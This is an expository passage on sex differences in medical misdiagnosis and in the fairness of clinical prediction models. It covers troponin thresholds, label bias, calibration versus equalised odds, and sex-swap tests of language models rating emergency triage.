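A narrower definition of misdiagnosis gives much lower rates. Healio's *ACS misdiagnosed more often in women vs. men* (2021) describes a study of patients with chest pain. Among those who had acute coronary syndrome (ACS), which covers heart attacks and unstable angina, doctors initially misdiagnosed 5% of the women and 3% of the men. The difference is only two percentage points, but the women's rate is two-thirds higher. Female sex remained a risk factor for misdiagnosis when the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

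Differences in symptoms explain part of the problem. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), a joint document from several international heart organisations, lists chest pain as the most common symptom in both sexes. Women more often have additional symptoms, such as nausea, breathlessness or pain between the shoulder blades, which patients and doctors are slower to connect with the heart. The document also discourages the words "typical" and "atypical", because doctors more often call women's symptoms "atypical", which may delay diagnosis. The UCI heart records, which many fairness studies use, classify chest pain using the same terms.

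Doctors may also be slower to think of a heart attack when the patient is a woman. *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms* reports a survey in which surgeons read about a patient who becomes ill after an operation, with more symptoms revealed at each question. At the first question, 75 of 135 surgeons (56%) suggested a heart attack for a male patient, compared with 16 of 50 (32%) for a female one. By the end, the gap had narrowed to 86% for the male patient and 80% for the female one, but the delay could still matter in an emergency. The survey isolates the effect of the patient's sex only if the symptoms were identical in both cases, and only 50 surgeons read the female case.

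*Short-Term Outcomes and Sex-Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, which covers 64,404 patients in Western Australia, found less inequality among the people who were actually ill. Nurses and doctors gave women less urgent triage categories than men, even after the researchers matched patients on other characteristics. But men were also more likely to die or be diagnosed with acute coronary syndrome within 30 days, so a lower priority for women in general could be a correct response to their lower average risk. Among matched patients who had one of those outcomes, the difference in triage between the sexes was not statistically significant. This comparison is the closest to equal opportunity, which concerns only ill people.

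### Separate troponin thresholds for women and men

Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks. A result counts as abnormal if it is higher than in 99% of healthy people. This limit is about twice as high in men as in women, so a single limit for everyone is too high for women and too low for men. A woman's troponin can then be well above the normal range for women and still be classed as normal.

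In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) tested a more sensitive troponin assay with separate limits for women and men. According to the review *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, which summarises the results for 1,126 patients, the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack doubled from 11% to 22%, while the share of men rose only from 19% to 21%. The extra diagnoses seem to have been meaningful, because 25% of the women identified only by the new limits died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 4% of the women without a heart attack.

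A much larger trial, with 48,282 patients in ten Scottish hospitals, tested what happened when doctors used the new limits (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019, *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*). Each hospital began with an older assay and one limit for both sexes, either 40 or 50 nanograms per litre. It then switched, at a randomly assigned early or late time, to the sensitive assay with limits of 16 for women and 34 for men. The laboratories ran both assays throughout but told doctors the result of only one.

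If the new limits are correct, the older assay missed 1,470 of the 4,991 women with heart muscle injury (29%) and 301 of the 5,369 men (6%). Many of these patients had an injury caused by another illness rather than a heart attack. A panel of doctors reviewed the cases and classified about a third of the missed women as having a type 1 heart attack, the classic kind that starts with a problem in a coronary artery. Among patients with type 1 heart attacks, the older assay missed 20% of the women and 4% of the men.

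Finding more ill women did not measurably help them. Before the change, 18% of women with heart muscle injury had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% after it. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the risk was 1.11 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33), which is consistent with anything from a small benefit to a moderate harm.

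One likely reason is that doctors often did not act on the results. After the change, 15% of women with heart muscle injury had a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 34% of men. Even among patients with a type 1 heart attack, 53% of women and 73% of men had an angiogram. The women were older on average, but women below the median age also received less treatment than men of the same age. Lee and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including treatments that worked less well in women. In the harm formula, the harm from a missed case is the benefit that detection would have brought, so equalising the rates of missed disease will help women less if they receive little treatment after a diagnosis.

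The trial also changed the assay and the limits at the same time, so it cannot show how much the separate limits achieved on their own. Some evidence supports separate limits. Women with troponin between 16 and 26, whom a single limit on the new assay would have classed as healthy, had about the same one-year risk as other newly identified women, roughly 13%. But a Swedish study of 12,489 patients, also described in *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, found that separate limits had no major effect on cardiovascular outcomes. *Sex-specific high-sensitivity troponin T cut-points have similar safety but lower efficacy* (2024), based on patients at eight American sites, found that they were no safer than a single limit.

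Two trials should give better comparisons. Lee and colleagues describe CODE-MI, a Canadian randomised trial designed to test separate limits for women and men against a single limit on a sensitive assay. The other, DANSPOT, is Danish and was still enrolling patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study of Population and Sex-specific Troponin Cutoffs*.

The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* nevertheless treats separate limits as necessary to avoid under-recognising heart attacks in women. It also points out that there is no gold standard independent of troponin for diagnosing a heart attack. Changing the limit therefore changes who counts as ill, and a model that scored well against the old diagnoses might score badly against the new ones.

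### Autistic girls and depressed men

Autism is another condition that doctors probably miss more often in girls. Among children with a diagnosis, boys outnumber girls by about four to one, but studies that look for autism in all children, diagnosed or not, tend to find a ratio closer to three to one. If the true ratio is three to one and doctors recognise every autistic boy, a diagnosed ratio of four to one means they recognise only 75 of every 100 autistic girls.

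Men are at a disadvantage with other conditions. Many doctors think of osteoporosis, the thinning of bones, as a disease of older women, and men who break a hip are less likely than women to have their bone density measured afterwards. Women receive about twice as many diagnoses of depression as men, yet in most countries more men die by suicide. This suggests that doctors miss depression in many men, although suicide rates also depend on other things, such as the method people choose.

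Men may also conceal symptoms. Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, notes that men with traditional ideas of masculinity may see recording their mood as a sign of weakness and stop using a mental health app early. Eating disorders can go unnoticed in both sexes, for different reasons. Stigma makes men less likely to disclose symptoms, which leaves few male cases for a model to learn from. Cho also describes models that missed anorexia far more often in women because the models mistook warning signs in social media posts for an ordinary interest in dieting.

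### How missing diagnoses can hide a gap

Equalised odds treats the recorded diagnoses as correct, so it can mislead when they are wrong more often for one group than for another (label bias).

Suppose 100 women in a dataset are ill, but doctors have diagnosed only 70 of them. The records list the other 30 as healthy. A model trained on these records flags 63 of the 70 diagnosed women and 3 of the 30 undiagnosed ones. A researcher who trusts the records calculates a true-positive rate of 63/70, or 0.90, but the real rate is 66/100, or 0.66.

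Now suppose there are also 1,000 men, of whom 100 are ill, and doctors have diagnosed all 100. The model flags 90 of the ill men, along with 10% of healthy people of each sex.

| | Men | Women according to the records | Women in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 63 | 66 |
| Healthy | 900 | 930 | 900 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 93 | 90 |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
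| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Measured against the records, the model satisfies equalised odds perfectly, but it actually misses 34 ill women and 10 ill men, a gap of 24 percentage points in the miss rate. The selection rates do little to reveal this gap. The model flags 18.0% of men and 15.6% of women, but the selection-rate formula predicts exactly this difference for a model with equal error rates, given the recorded prevalence of 10% in men and 7% in women.

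A better model can look less fair. If it flagged all 30 undiagnosed women, its real true-positive rate for women would rise to 0.93, slightly above the men's. But those 30 correct results would be counted as false positives because the women have no recorded diagnosis, so the women's measured false-positive rate would rise from 10% to 12.9%. The measured equalised odds gap would grow from zero to almost 3 percentage points.

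Doctors' missed diagnoses could affect comparisons between the two kinds of model. A classical model may learn to repeat them from its training records and be scored as correct. A zero-shot language model may have learned similar patterns from medical texts, but if it does identify some of the undiagnosed women as ill, the test will count those predictions as mistakes.

If researchers can estimate what share of ill women have a diagnosis, they can calculate how wrong the measured rate might be:

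real TPR = share diagnosed × TPR among the diagnosed + share undiagnosed × TPR among the undiagnosed

In the example, the real true-positive rate for women is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66. The rate among undiagnosed women is normally unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, so the real true-positive rate could be anything from 0.63 to 0.93. That range is too wide to establish whether the model works as well for women as for men.

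Heart disease data have this problem in several forms. In the Scottish trial, diagnoses based on the older troponin assay would have missed a fifth of the type 1 heart attacks in women. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the review panel may also have missed some, because only half as many women as men had angiograms for it to examine. The UCI label is based only on the major vessels, so women whose heart disease affects only smaller vessels are labelled healthy.

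### An autism algorithm and the measures it learned from

Bias can also enter through the information a model receives. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 639 toddlers already receiving help for developmental delays in Illinois. About 30% were girls. The algorithm, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, combined questionnaires with the TELE-ASD-PEDS, in which a clinician watches the child over video, and the Toddler Autism Symptom Interview with a caregiver. An expert team judged 80% of the children to be autistic.

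Among children whose data were held back for testing, the algorithm recognised 90% of those with autism and correctly cleared 84% of the others. Kaat and colleagues aimed for equalised odds gaps below 10 percentage points, but the gap between boys and girls was 25 points. When they calculated the gaps for the two existing measures on their own, those measures also failed several fairness criteria across sex, race and other characteristics. They concluded that the algorithm had carried forward existing biases and added none of its own.

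That conclusion does not fit the results for sex very well. The combined algorithm had a larger equalised odds gap between boys and girls than either the video observation (16 points) or the interview (1.7 points). The type of error also changed, which would not have happened if the algorithm had simply passed on the old errors. The existing measures tended to label too many children autistic, whereas the algorithm missed more autistic children than it wrongly flagged.

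The algorithm produced no false positives among girls and more false negatives among boys, so the results don't show that it missed more girls, either. Kaat and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of false positives in girls and other disadvantaged groups may indicate underdiagnosis, but a more accurate test would also have a low false-positive rate. Only 41 children in the test group were not autistic, so a few false positives among boys can create a gap of this size.

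The expert diagnoses make the study more reliable than one based on ordinary medical records, since the same team assessed every child. But the experts based their diagnoses on recordings of the same observation and interview that supplied the algorithm's data. If a girl's autism did not show in either, the experts and the algorithm could both have missed it, and the study would have counted her as a correct result in its fairness figures.

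## Why do trained models and language models treat women and men differently?

A classical model can miss a larger share of ill women than of ill men even if it gives every patient the correct risk, because risks may be distributed differently in the two sexes while the clinic uses one threshold for both. Gaps also arise when the training data contain few women or the recorded measurements predict disease less well in one sex. A language model given no example patients cannot learn a bias from local records, but the word "female" or "male" in a prompt can still change its answer through associations it learned in pretraining.

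### Correct risks with unequal errors

Suppose a model gives each patient a risk of either 0.6 or 0.1. The risks are perfectly calibrated, so 60% of both the women and the men in the higher-risk group are ill. That group contains 400 of 1,000 men but 100 of 1,000 women. A clinic flags everyone with a risk above 0.5.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.6, flagged | 400 (240 ill) | 100 (60 ill) |
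| Risk 0.1, cleared | 600 (60 ill) | 900 (90 ill) |
| Prevalence | 300/1,000 = 30% | 150/1,000 = 15% |
| True-positive rate | 240/300 = 0.80 | 60/150 = 0.40 |
| False-positive rate | 160/700 = 0.23 | 40/850 = 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value | 240/400 = 0.60 | 60/100 = 0.60 |

The model misses 60% of ill women and 20% of ill men, although a woman and a man with the same risk always get the same decision. Most of the ill women have a risk of only 0.1 because their measurements look like those of 810 healthy women. To catch 80% of ill women, the same share as for men, the clinic would have to flag 600 women from this low-risk group. Of these, 540 would be healthy, and the women's false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 68%.

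When two groups have different spreads of risk, their error rates will usually differ too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. Moving a decision threshold slightly affects only patients whose risk is near it, but error rates average over everyone, including patients far above or below it. Such a difference in error rates reflects the shapes of the two risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

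*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups with outcome rates of 50% and 30%. At any threshold used for both groups, the group with the 50% rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. In simple cases like this, a model will therefore tend to miss a disease more often in the sex that has it less often.

A calibrated model can still perform worse than it could for one or both sexes. Suppose a blood test could distinguish the 90 missed women from healthy women, but the developers had left it out. The predicted risks would still be calibrated, but the gap would result from the developers' choice of what to measure.

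Researchers can check how much of a gap comes from different spreads of risk by weighting the patients. In the example, counting each high-risk woman four times and each low-risk woman as two-thirds of a person gives the women the same spread of risk as the men. The women's true-positive rate becomes 0.80 and the gap disappears. If a gap remained, the spread of risk could not be the whole explanation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends reporting similar weighted comparisons alongside the ordinary figures, which still matter because they reflect the 90 ill women who go home undiagnosed.

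A simulation shows that a better model can look more biased. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 patients from a formula that made men less likely than otherwise identical women to return to hospital within 30 days. They trained a random forest and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a risk. The regression identified 70.6% of the women who returned and 45.0% of the men, while the forest identified 60.8% of the women and 53.3% of the men.

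Alu and colleagues conclude that the forest was less biased than the regression. But the sex difference was built into the simulated data, and the regression, which has the same form as the formula used to simulate them, predicted better (AUROC 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the forest). Some of the regression's larger gap between women and men probably comes from its better predictions.

However, the regression exaggerated the difference. The formula subtracted 0.30 from men's scores, while the regression learned to subtract 0.73. For a man otherwise identical to a woman with a predicted risk of 0.60, the regression would predict a risk of 0.42, whereas subtracting the true 0.30 from his score would give a risk of 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, he would be sent home only because of the exaggeration.

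The size of the gap also did not reliably reflect how strongly sex affected the outcome. When Alu and colleagues raised the built-in difference between the sexes from 0.10 to 0.80 in steps, the regression's gap in true-positive rates was 16, 35, 26, 20 and then 30 percentage points.

### Few women and weaker predictors

A model's error rates can differ between women and men even when the illness is equally common in both. Suppose 30% of each sex is ill and the men have the same risks as before. The measurements are less informative for women, so the model gives 200 women a risk of 0.6 and the other 800 a risk of 0.225. These risks are calibrated too, since 120 women in the first group and 180 in the second are ill. The model again detects only 40% of ill women (120 of 300), compared with 80% of ill men.

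Something like this may happen in the heart failure data that Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) examined in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*. The dataset covers 299 patients, 105 of them women, and the model predicts which patients died. The death rates were almost equal, at 32.4% for women and 32.0% for men.

One of the main predictors is ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. It averaged 31% in men who died and 39% in men who survived. The averages for women were 38% and 42%, about half as far apart, and the women's values were more spread out. A low ejection fraction is therefore a weaker warning sign in these women. Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, separated survivors from non-survivors at least as well in women as in men, so a model that relied more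 on it might have a smaller gender gap.

Having few women in the training data makes it harder for a model to learn such differences. A decision tree can learn separate rules for women if it branches on sex first, but it must then learn them from the women's records alone. If 80 of 400 training patients are women, four further yes-or-no tests leave an average of five women in each leaf, so one more ill woman in a leaf of that size changes its estimated risk by 20 percentage points. If the tree doesn't branch on sex, it applies the same cut-offs to everyone, and these will mostly suit men because the algorithm chooses the cut-offs that work best over all the patients.

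Researchers rarely checked for the resulting gaps. Straw and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on predicting heart failure from biochemical data, and only three mentioned differences in performance between the sexes.

### Liver and heart models before and after balancing

In the best-known liver study, *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) rebuilt four kinds of model that earlier papers had reported as accurate. They used the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, which has records of 441 men and 142 women, and trained and tested each model 100 times on different random splits of the data.

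All four models missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men. The gap was 21 percentage points for the random forest and 24 for logistic regression, but less than 3 for a support vector machine. The models' false alarm rates were also 7 to 18 points higher for men. With 92 ill women and 324 ill men in the dataset, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 20 points.

It is less clear whether the forest ranked women poorly or just gave them lower risks. A model that flags women less often, whether they are ill or healthy, may only need a lower threshold for them. Comparing AUROCs calculated from the predicted risks should settle this, but the published AUROC gaps match a calculation from the models' yes-or-no answers. An AUROC calculated that way is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of healthy people cleared. For the forest, the true-positive rate was 21.02 points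 higher for men than for women, and the share of healthy people cleared was 7.42 points lower. This gives (21.02 − 7.42)/2 = 6.80 points, exactly the published AUROC gap. The same calculation reproduces the AUROC gaps in the 2024 heart study, so neither study separates poor ranking from an unsuitable threshold.

Straw and Wu then balanced the data with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial patients between pairs of similar real ones. For example, it might add a woman with an albumin level of 3.2 between two women with levels of 3.0 and 3.4. Balancing reduced the random forest's gap in missed disease from 21 points to 13 but widened logistic regression's from 24 to 29. The support vector machine went from missing more women to missing slightly more men.

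The "balanced" data had equal numbers of women and men, but liver disease was less common among the women. In the original records, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had the disease. After balancing, 31% of the women and 54% of the men had it. A model trained on the balanced data learns that women are much less likely to be ill, so it predicts lower risks for them. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of including more women.

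Straw and colleagues repeated the exercise with random forests on the heart failure data and on a dataset for coronary artery disease, the narrowing of the heart's arteries. The table gives the share of positive cases (deaths in the first dataset, coronary artery disease in the second) that the forests missed.

| Training data | Heart failure: women | Heart failure: men | Coronary disease: women | Coronary disease: men |
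|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 28% | 25% | 13% |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 85% | 67% | 5% | 12% |
| Women only | 74% | 67% | 4% | 23% |
| Men only | 79% | 65% | 22% | 12% |

The two datasets gave opposite results. In the coronary data, balancing reversed the gap, and predictions for each sex were best or nearly best when the model was trained on that sex. In the heart failure data, every change made the forests much worse for both sexes, and balancing widened the gap from 7.5 points to 17.8. Straw and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the diseases themselves or from mixing patients whose warning signs conflict.

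The artificial patients are another possible explanation. With equal numbers of women and men, the heart failure model missed 85% of deaths in women yet was right about 78% of women overall. If 32.4% of the women died, the missed deaths alone would be errors for about 28% of women, so accuracy could not exceed about 72%. The test data therefore probably included artificial women, who died less often. If so, the balanced and original models were tested on different patients, and their error rates are not comparable. In the coronary data, artificial women in the test set might also have closely resembled women in the training set, which would make the 5% miss rate misleadingly low.

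The 7.5-point gap in the original heart failure data is also small, amounting to fewer than three of the 34 women who died. Straw and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but their test treats 100 reshuffles of the same patients as 100 new samples.

Newer studies of single-sex training also have conflicting results. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* compared eight algorithms for predicting this disease, in which fat builds up in the liver. The best model for men had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.681 for women and 0.769 for everyone. Training a separate model for women therefore did not close the gap, which suggests that the measurements themselves are less useful for distinguishing women with the disease from women without it. *Introducing FREMML*, on fracture risk, found similar AUROCs for women-only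 (0.73) and men-only (0.75) models, but a single model trained on both sexes did better than either. Separate models can learn different patterns for each sex, but each is trained on fewer patients.

Models do not always miss more cases and raise fewer false alarms in women than in men. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, neural networks for detecting pneumonia had similar sensitivity in both sexes, with a gap of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5 to 9), but their false alarm rate was 7 points higher among healthy women than among healthy men.

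### Anorexia in women's and men's tweets

*Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* (Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues, 2023) trained several kinds of model to detect signs of anorexia in the Spanish-language tweets of 503 people. Most of the models missed positive cases about twice as often in women as in men. Neither a shortage of women nor a lower prevalence among them can explain this gap. Women made up 127 of the 177 positive cases, and 45% of the women were positive compared with 23% of the men, both of which should have made anorexia easier to detect in women.

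Solans Noguero and colleagues suspect that the cause is women's ordinary interest in dieting, which Cho also mentions. If so, tweets about food would help to identify ill men but do little to separate ill women from healthy ones. The experts who labelled the accounts seem to have had the same difficulty, since four of the five matched the final labels better for men than for women.

Training a separate model for each gender widened the gap in missed cases between women and men, by up to 500% for one neural network. Apparently, the men's tweets had helped the model trained on both genders to recognise anorexia in women.

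The size of the gap is uncertain. The abstract gives miss rates of 8.2% for women and 0.5% for men, while a later table gives 13.6% and 1.2% for logistic regression. Both rates for men amount to less than one missed case among the 50 ill men. Some people were probably also in the wrong group, because a program inferred their gender from names, profile text and pictures with about 84% accuracy.

### How a stated sex changes a language model's answer

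A language model bases the probability of each token on all the text before it, so the word "female" in the first line of a prompt can affect the diagnosis. If its pretraining texts describe heart attacks mostly in men, the model will tend to give "heart attack" a higher probability when a man has chest pain than when a woman has the same pain.

Some of these associations are medically sound, since many diseases are more common in one sex. Others may reflect stereotypes, or label bias from doctors overlooking a disease in women. Pretraining does not separate the two kinds, because both help the model predict the next word.

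Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, looked for such associations with 50 invented cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They left out the patient's sex and asked four models to guess it. GPT-4o-mini answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four always chose "female" for psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology, and "male" for cardiology and urology.

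Real differences in prevalence would not justify such uniform answers. Tsintsiper and colleagues note that women have depression and anxiety about 1.5 to 2 times as often as men. The models made these guesses at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and a setting of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the two possible answers and rescales them to sum to 1. A model that gave "female" a two-in-three probability would then answer "female" 80% of the time, not 100%.

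But 50 cases spread over 44 specialties leave about one case per specialty, each repeated ten times. "Always female in psychiatry" may describe a single patient whose other details happened to suggest a woman. When the models could abstain from guessing, GPT-4o-mini always did, and the others did in 58% to 84% of cases.

The more relevant experiment is a sex-swap test, which changes only the patient's stated sex. Tsintsiper and colleagues asked language models for the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. The two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o-mini. On average, the lists shared roughly four of their five diagnoses.

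Sex may have caused only some of those differences. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and the study doesn't describe comparing two sets of answers for the same sex. The lists also overlapped less as the temperature rose. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of all named diagnoses that appeared in both lists fell from 0.76 at the lowest temperature to 0.50 at the highest. The cases were the same throughout, so much of the disagreement at high temperatures was probably random.

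### Swapping the sex of emergency patients

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports the largest swap test. Young and Matthews wrote short patient descriptions based on records from a Boston emergency department, including each patient's complaint, vital signs, medical history and medications, and gave each patient an invented first name. For 9,346 of these descriptions, they made a second version with the other sex and a matching name. Five models rated each case from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), using four different prompts, for a total of 374,275 ratings.

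With the standard prompt, the swap changed the rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Young and Matthews also report the ratio of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent rating to pairs in which the male version did. The table splits the changes by direction, based on these ratios. The last column comes from a prompt that removed name, age and sex.

| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Difference, in points | Different ratings with name, age and sex removed |
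|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | +4.4 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | +1.7 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | +0.5 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 | 63.5% |

Removing those details should make the two versions of a patient identical, so any differences in the last column are probably random. Nemotron still rated 63.5% of these pairs differently, so its flip rate of 43.8% is weak evidence that sex affected its ratings. DeepSeek and Mistral had about as many differences with the sex removed as with it included.

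Young and Matthews measured random variation directly only for Gemini. They ran 499 cases twice, and two ratings changed. They treat any flip rate above 5% as evidence of sensitivity to gender, but that threshold looks too low for at least three of the other four models. The shorter prompt may also have made the models less stable, so the last column is only a rough guide to random variation in the standard runs.

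The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random variation should favour each sex equally often. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44), and for Gemini the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52). The imbalance was largest for chest pain in both models. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 chest pain cases and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.8 to 1.

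Part of the difference in those ratings could reflect real risk, since men who arrive with chest pain have a higher average risk of a heart attack, as the Western Australian study of emergency patients found. The swap test can't show whether the ratings were wrong, because it has no correct answer for the invented version of the patient. But if a woman's complaint, vital signs and history all call for immediate treatment, a lower average risk among women is a poor reason to make her wait. Gemini's ratio was 2.0 among the patients whom the triage nurses had put in the most urgent category.

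Gemini's bias also grew with the patient's age, from a ratio of 0.91 in patients under 45 to 2.13 in those 65 and over. Young and Matthews cite research that found doctors' worst results with heart attacks are in younger women, so the model does not seem to have simply copied doctors' behaviour.

In follow-up tests on DeepSeek, the stated sex mattered more than the name. Changing only the sex gave a ratio of 1.57, while changing the name to another of the same sex gave 1.02. Gemini's follow-up results are hard to interpret. Changing only the sex altered 19.2% of its ratings, more than changing both name and sex did, but changing the name to another of the same sex altered almost as many (18.5%). These runs used a different server from the main ones, so if Young and Matthews compared them with ratings from the original server, the switch alone could have caused many of the changes.

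Young and Matthews describe an earlier study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which a model rated patients less severe about 2.1% more often when its input identified them as female. On the same scale, the effect Young and Matthews found was about twice as large for DeepSeek and slightly smaller for Gemini. They call their effects substantially larger than the Bordeaux result, but they compare a ratio with a difference.

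### Swap tests and equalised odds answer different questions

A swap test checks whether a patient's result would change if only the stated sex were different. Equalised odds is met when a model makes errors equally often among real women and real men. These groups may also differ in symptoms, blood results, age and prevalence of disease, which a swap test holds constant.

Troponin tests show how the two can conflict. The older test in the Scottish trial would pass a swap test because it used one limit for both sexes, yet it missed a much larger share of heart attacks in women than in men. The newer test has separate limits, so by design it fails the swap test at a level of 20, which counts as abnormal for a woman and normal for a man.

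A model can also fail a swap test for bad reasons and still satisfy equalised odds. Suppose it misses 20 of 100 ill women because it gives too little weight to nausea in women, and 20 of 100 ill men because it gives too little weight to back pain in men. Swapping the sex would change the result for many of these patients, but the true-positive rate is 80% for both women and men.

Opposite errors can cancel out in the same way in demographic parity. In the triage audit, Young and Matthews measured parity as the difference in how often women and men received one of the two most urgent ratings, and they had set 5 percentage points as the acceptable limit. DeepSeek's gap was only 2.4 points, so it would have passed an audit that checked only parity, despite the chest pain results.

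DeepSeek also did well on calibration. Among patients with the same rating, the hospital's admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Young and Matthews present this as evidence that a model can be well calibrated and still biased. But they seem to have included both versions of each patient in the calculation, each with the real patient's outcome. If so, the "women" and "men" were largely the same people, and we would expect their admission rates to be similar.

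A useless model can also pass a swap test. If it flagged every patient, its answer would never change when the patient's sex was swapped. When Young and Matthews told Gemini to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Its parity gap shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2, but its agreement with the nurses fell almost to chance.

Unlike equalised odds, swap tests don't need diagnoses, so diagnoses missing from the records cannot distort them. They are most useful for testing whether the stated sex affects a model's answers, provided that researchers also measure how often the answers change when the input stays the same. To find out how many ill women and ill men a model misses, researchers need to compare real patients with known diagnoses.

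### Error rates among real women and men

Studies of gender gaps in language models have mostly found small average differences, with wide uncertainty. An early example, *Underneath the Numbers* (Spitale, Cheong and Gunes, 2024), tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Bard on estimating depression from interview transcripts. GPT-3.5 predicted best, but Llama 2 came closest to equal treatment on most of the fairness measures. On one of the two datasets, Llama 2's true-positive rates for women and men differed by a factor of only 1.04.

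More recent models show small gaps in reading chest X-rays. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had similar sensitivity in women and men for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs. The clearest differences were in false alarms. Gemini correctly cleared 49% of men without an enlarged heart but 41% of women without one, a gap of 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.2). Claude had a gap of 7.5 points for fluid in the lungs (0.4 to 14.7). With several models, findings and measures compared, one or two intervals could easily exclude zero narrowly by chance.

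The direction of the gender gap can differ by condition. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, for example, found that both logistic regression and a prompted GPT model had higher sensitivity for women than for men on at least one test set.

The most detailed gender results come from Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*. They gave 11 open models partial transcripts of interviews with 373 people. Specialists had judged most of these people to be at high risk of psychosis. The models scored up to 15 kinds of symptom, such as unusual thoughts or hearing voices. The table shows the gaps for the most accurate model, Llama-3.3-70B, in percentage points relative to men, with 95% confidence intervals.

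| Measure | Women | Non-binary participants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −2 (−5 to 0.2) | +18 (10 to 26) |
| True-positive rate | +2 (−6 to 10) | +10 (−2 to 21) |
| False-positive rate | −1 (−3 to 1) | +6 (−0.5 to 13) |

The gaps between women and men are close to zero, and the false-positive gap is unlikely to be more than a few points. The true-positive gap is less certain, with an interval that runs from the model detecting 6 points fewer of the symptoms in women than in men to 10 points more. The uncertainty may be larger than this, because each person contributed several symptom scores, and scores from one person tend to be alike.

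Non-binary people made up 4.4% of the participants, or about 16 people. The model's errors alone can't explain their 18-point gap in selection rate. If symptoms had been equally common in both groups, that gap would be between the other two gaps, 6 and 10 points. Specialists must therefore have recorded more symptoms among the non-binary participants, which partly explains why the model flagged them more often.

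## When does a small gap between women and men mean little?

A small gap between women and men is reassuring only if the model also detects most ill people of both sexes. The gap can be small because the model predicts badly for both sexes, or because its threshold is so low that it flags nearly everyone. A test set with few ill people can miss a large gap, and one with an artificial mix of patients can make opposite errors cancel out.

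### Weak predictions have small gaps

Suppose a program diagnoses patients by tossing a coin. It flags about half of the ill people and half of the healthy people of each sex, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, even though it misses about half of the people who are ill.

The selection-rate formula implies that when prevalence differs between groups, a model can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if it selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate, which makes it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applicants from two groups, in which 33% and 10% repay on time. A model that selects 30% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in each group meets both conditions. But only 10% of the applicants it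 selects from the second group repay on time, the same as in the whole group, so the selection doesn't help the bank. If the model improves to select 70% of good payers and still selects 30% of bad payers, the two groups' selection rates differ by 9 percentage points.

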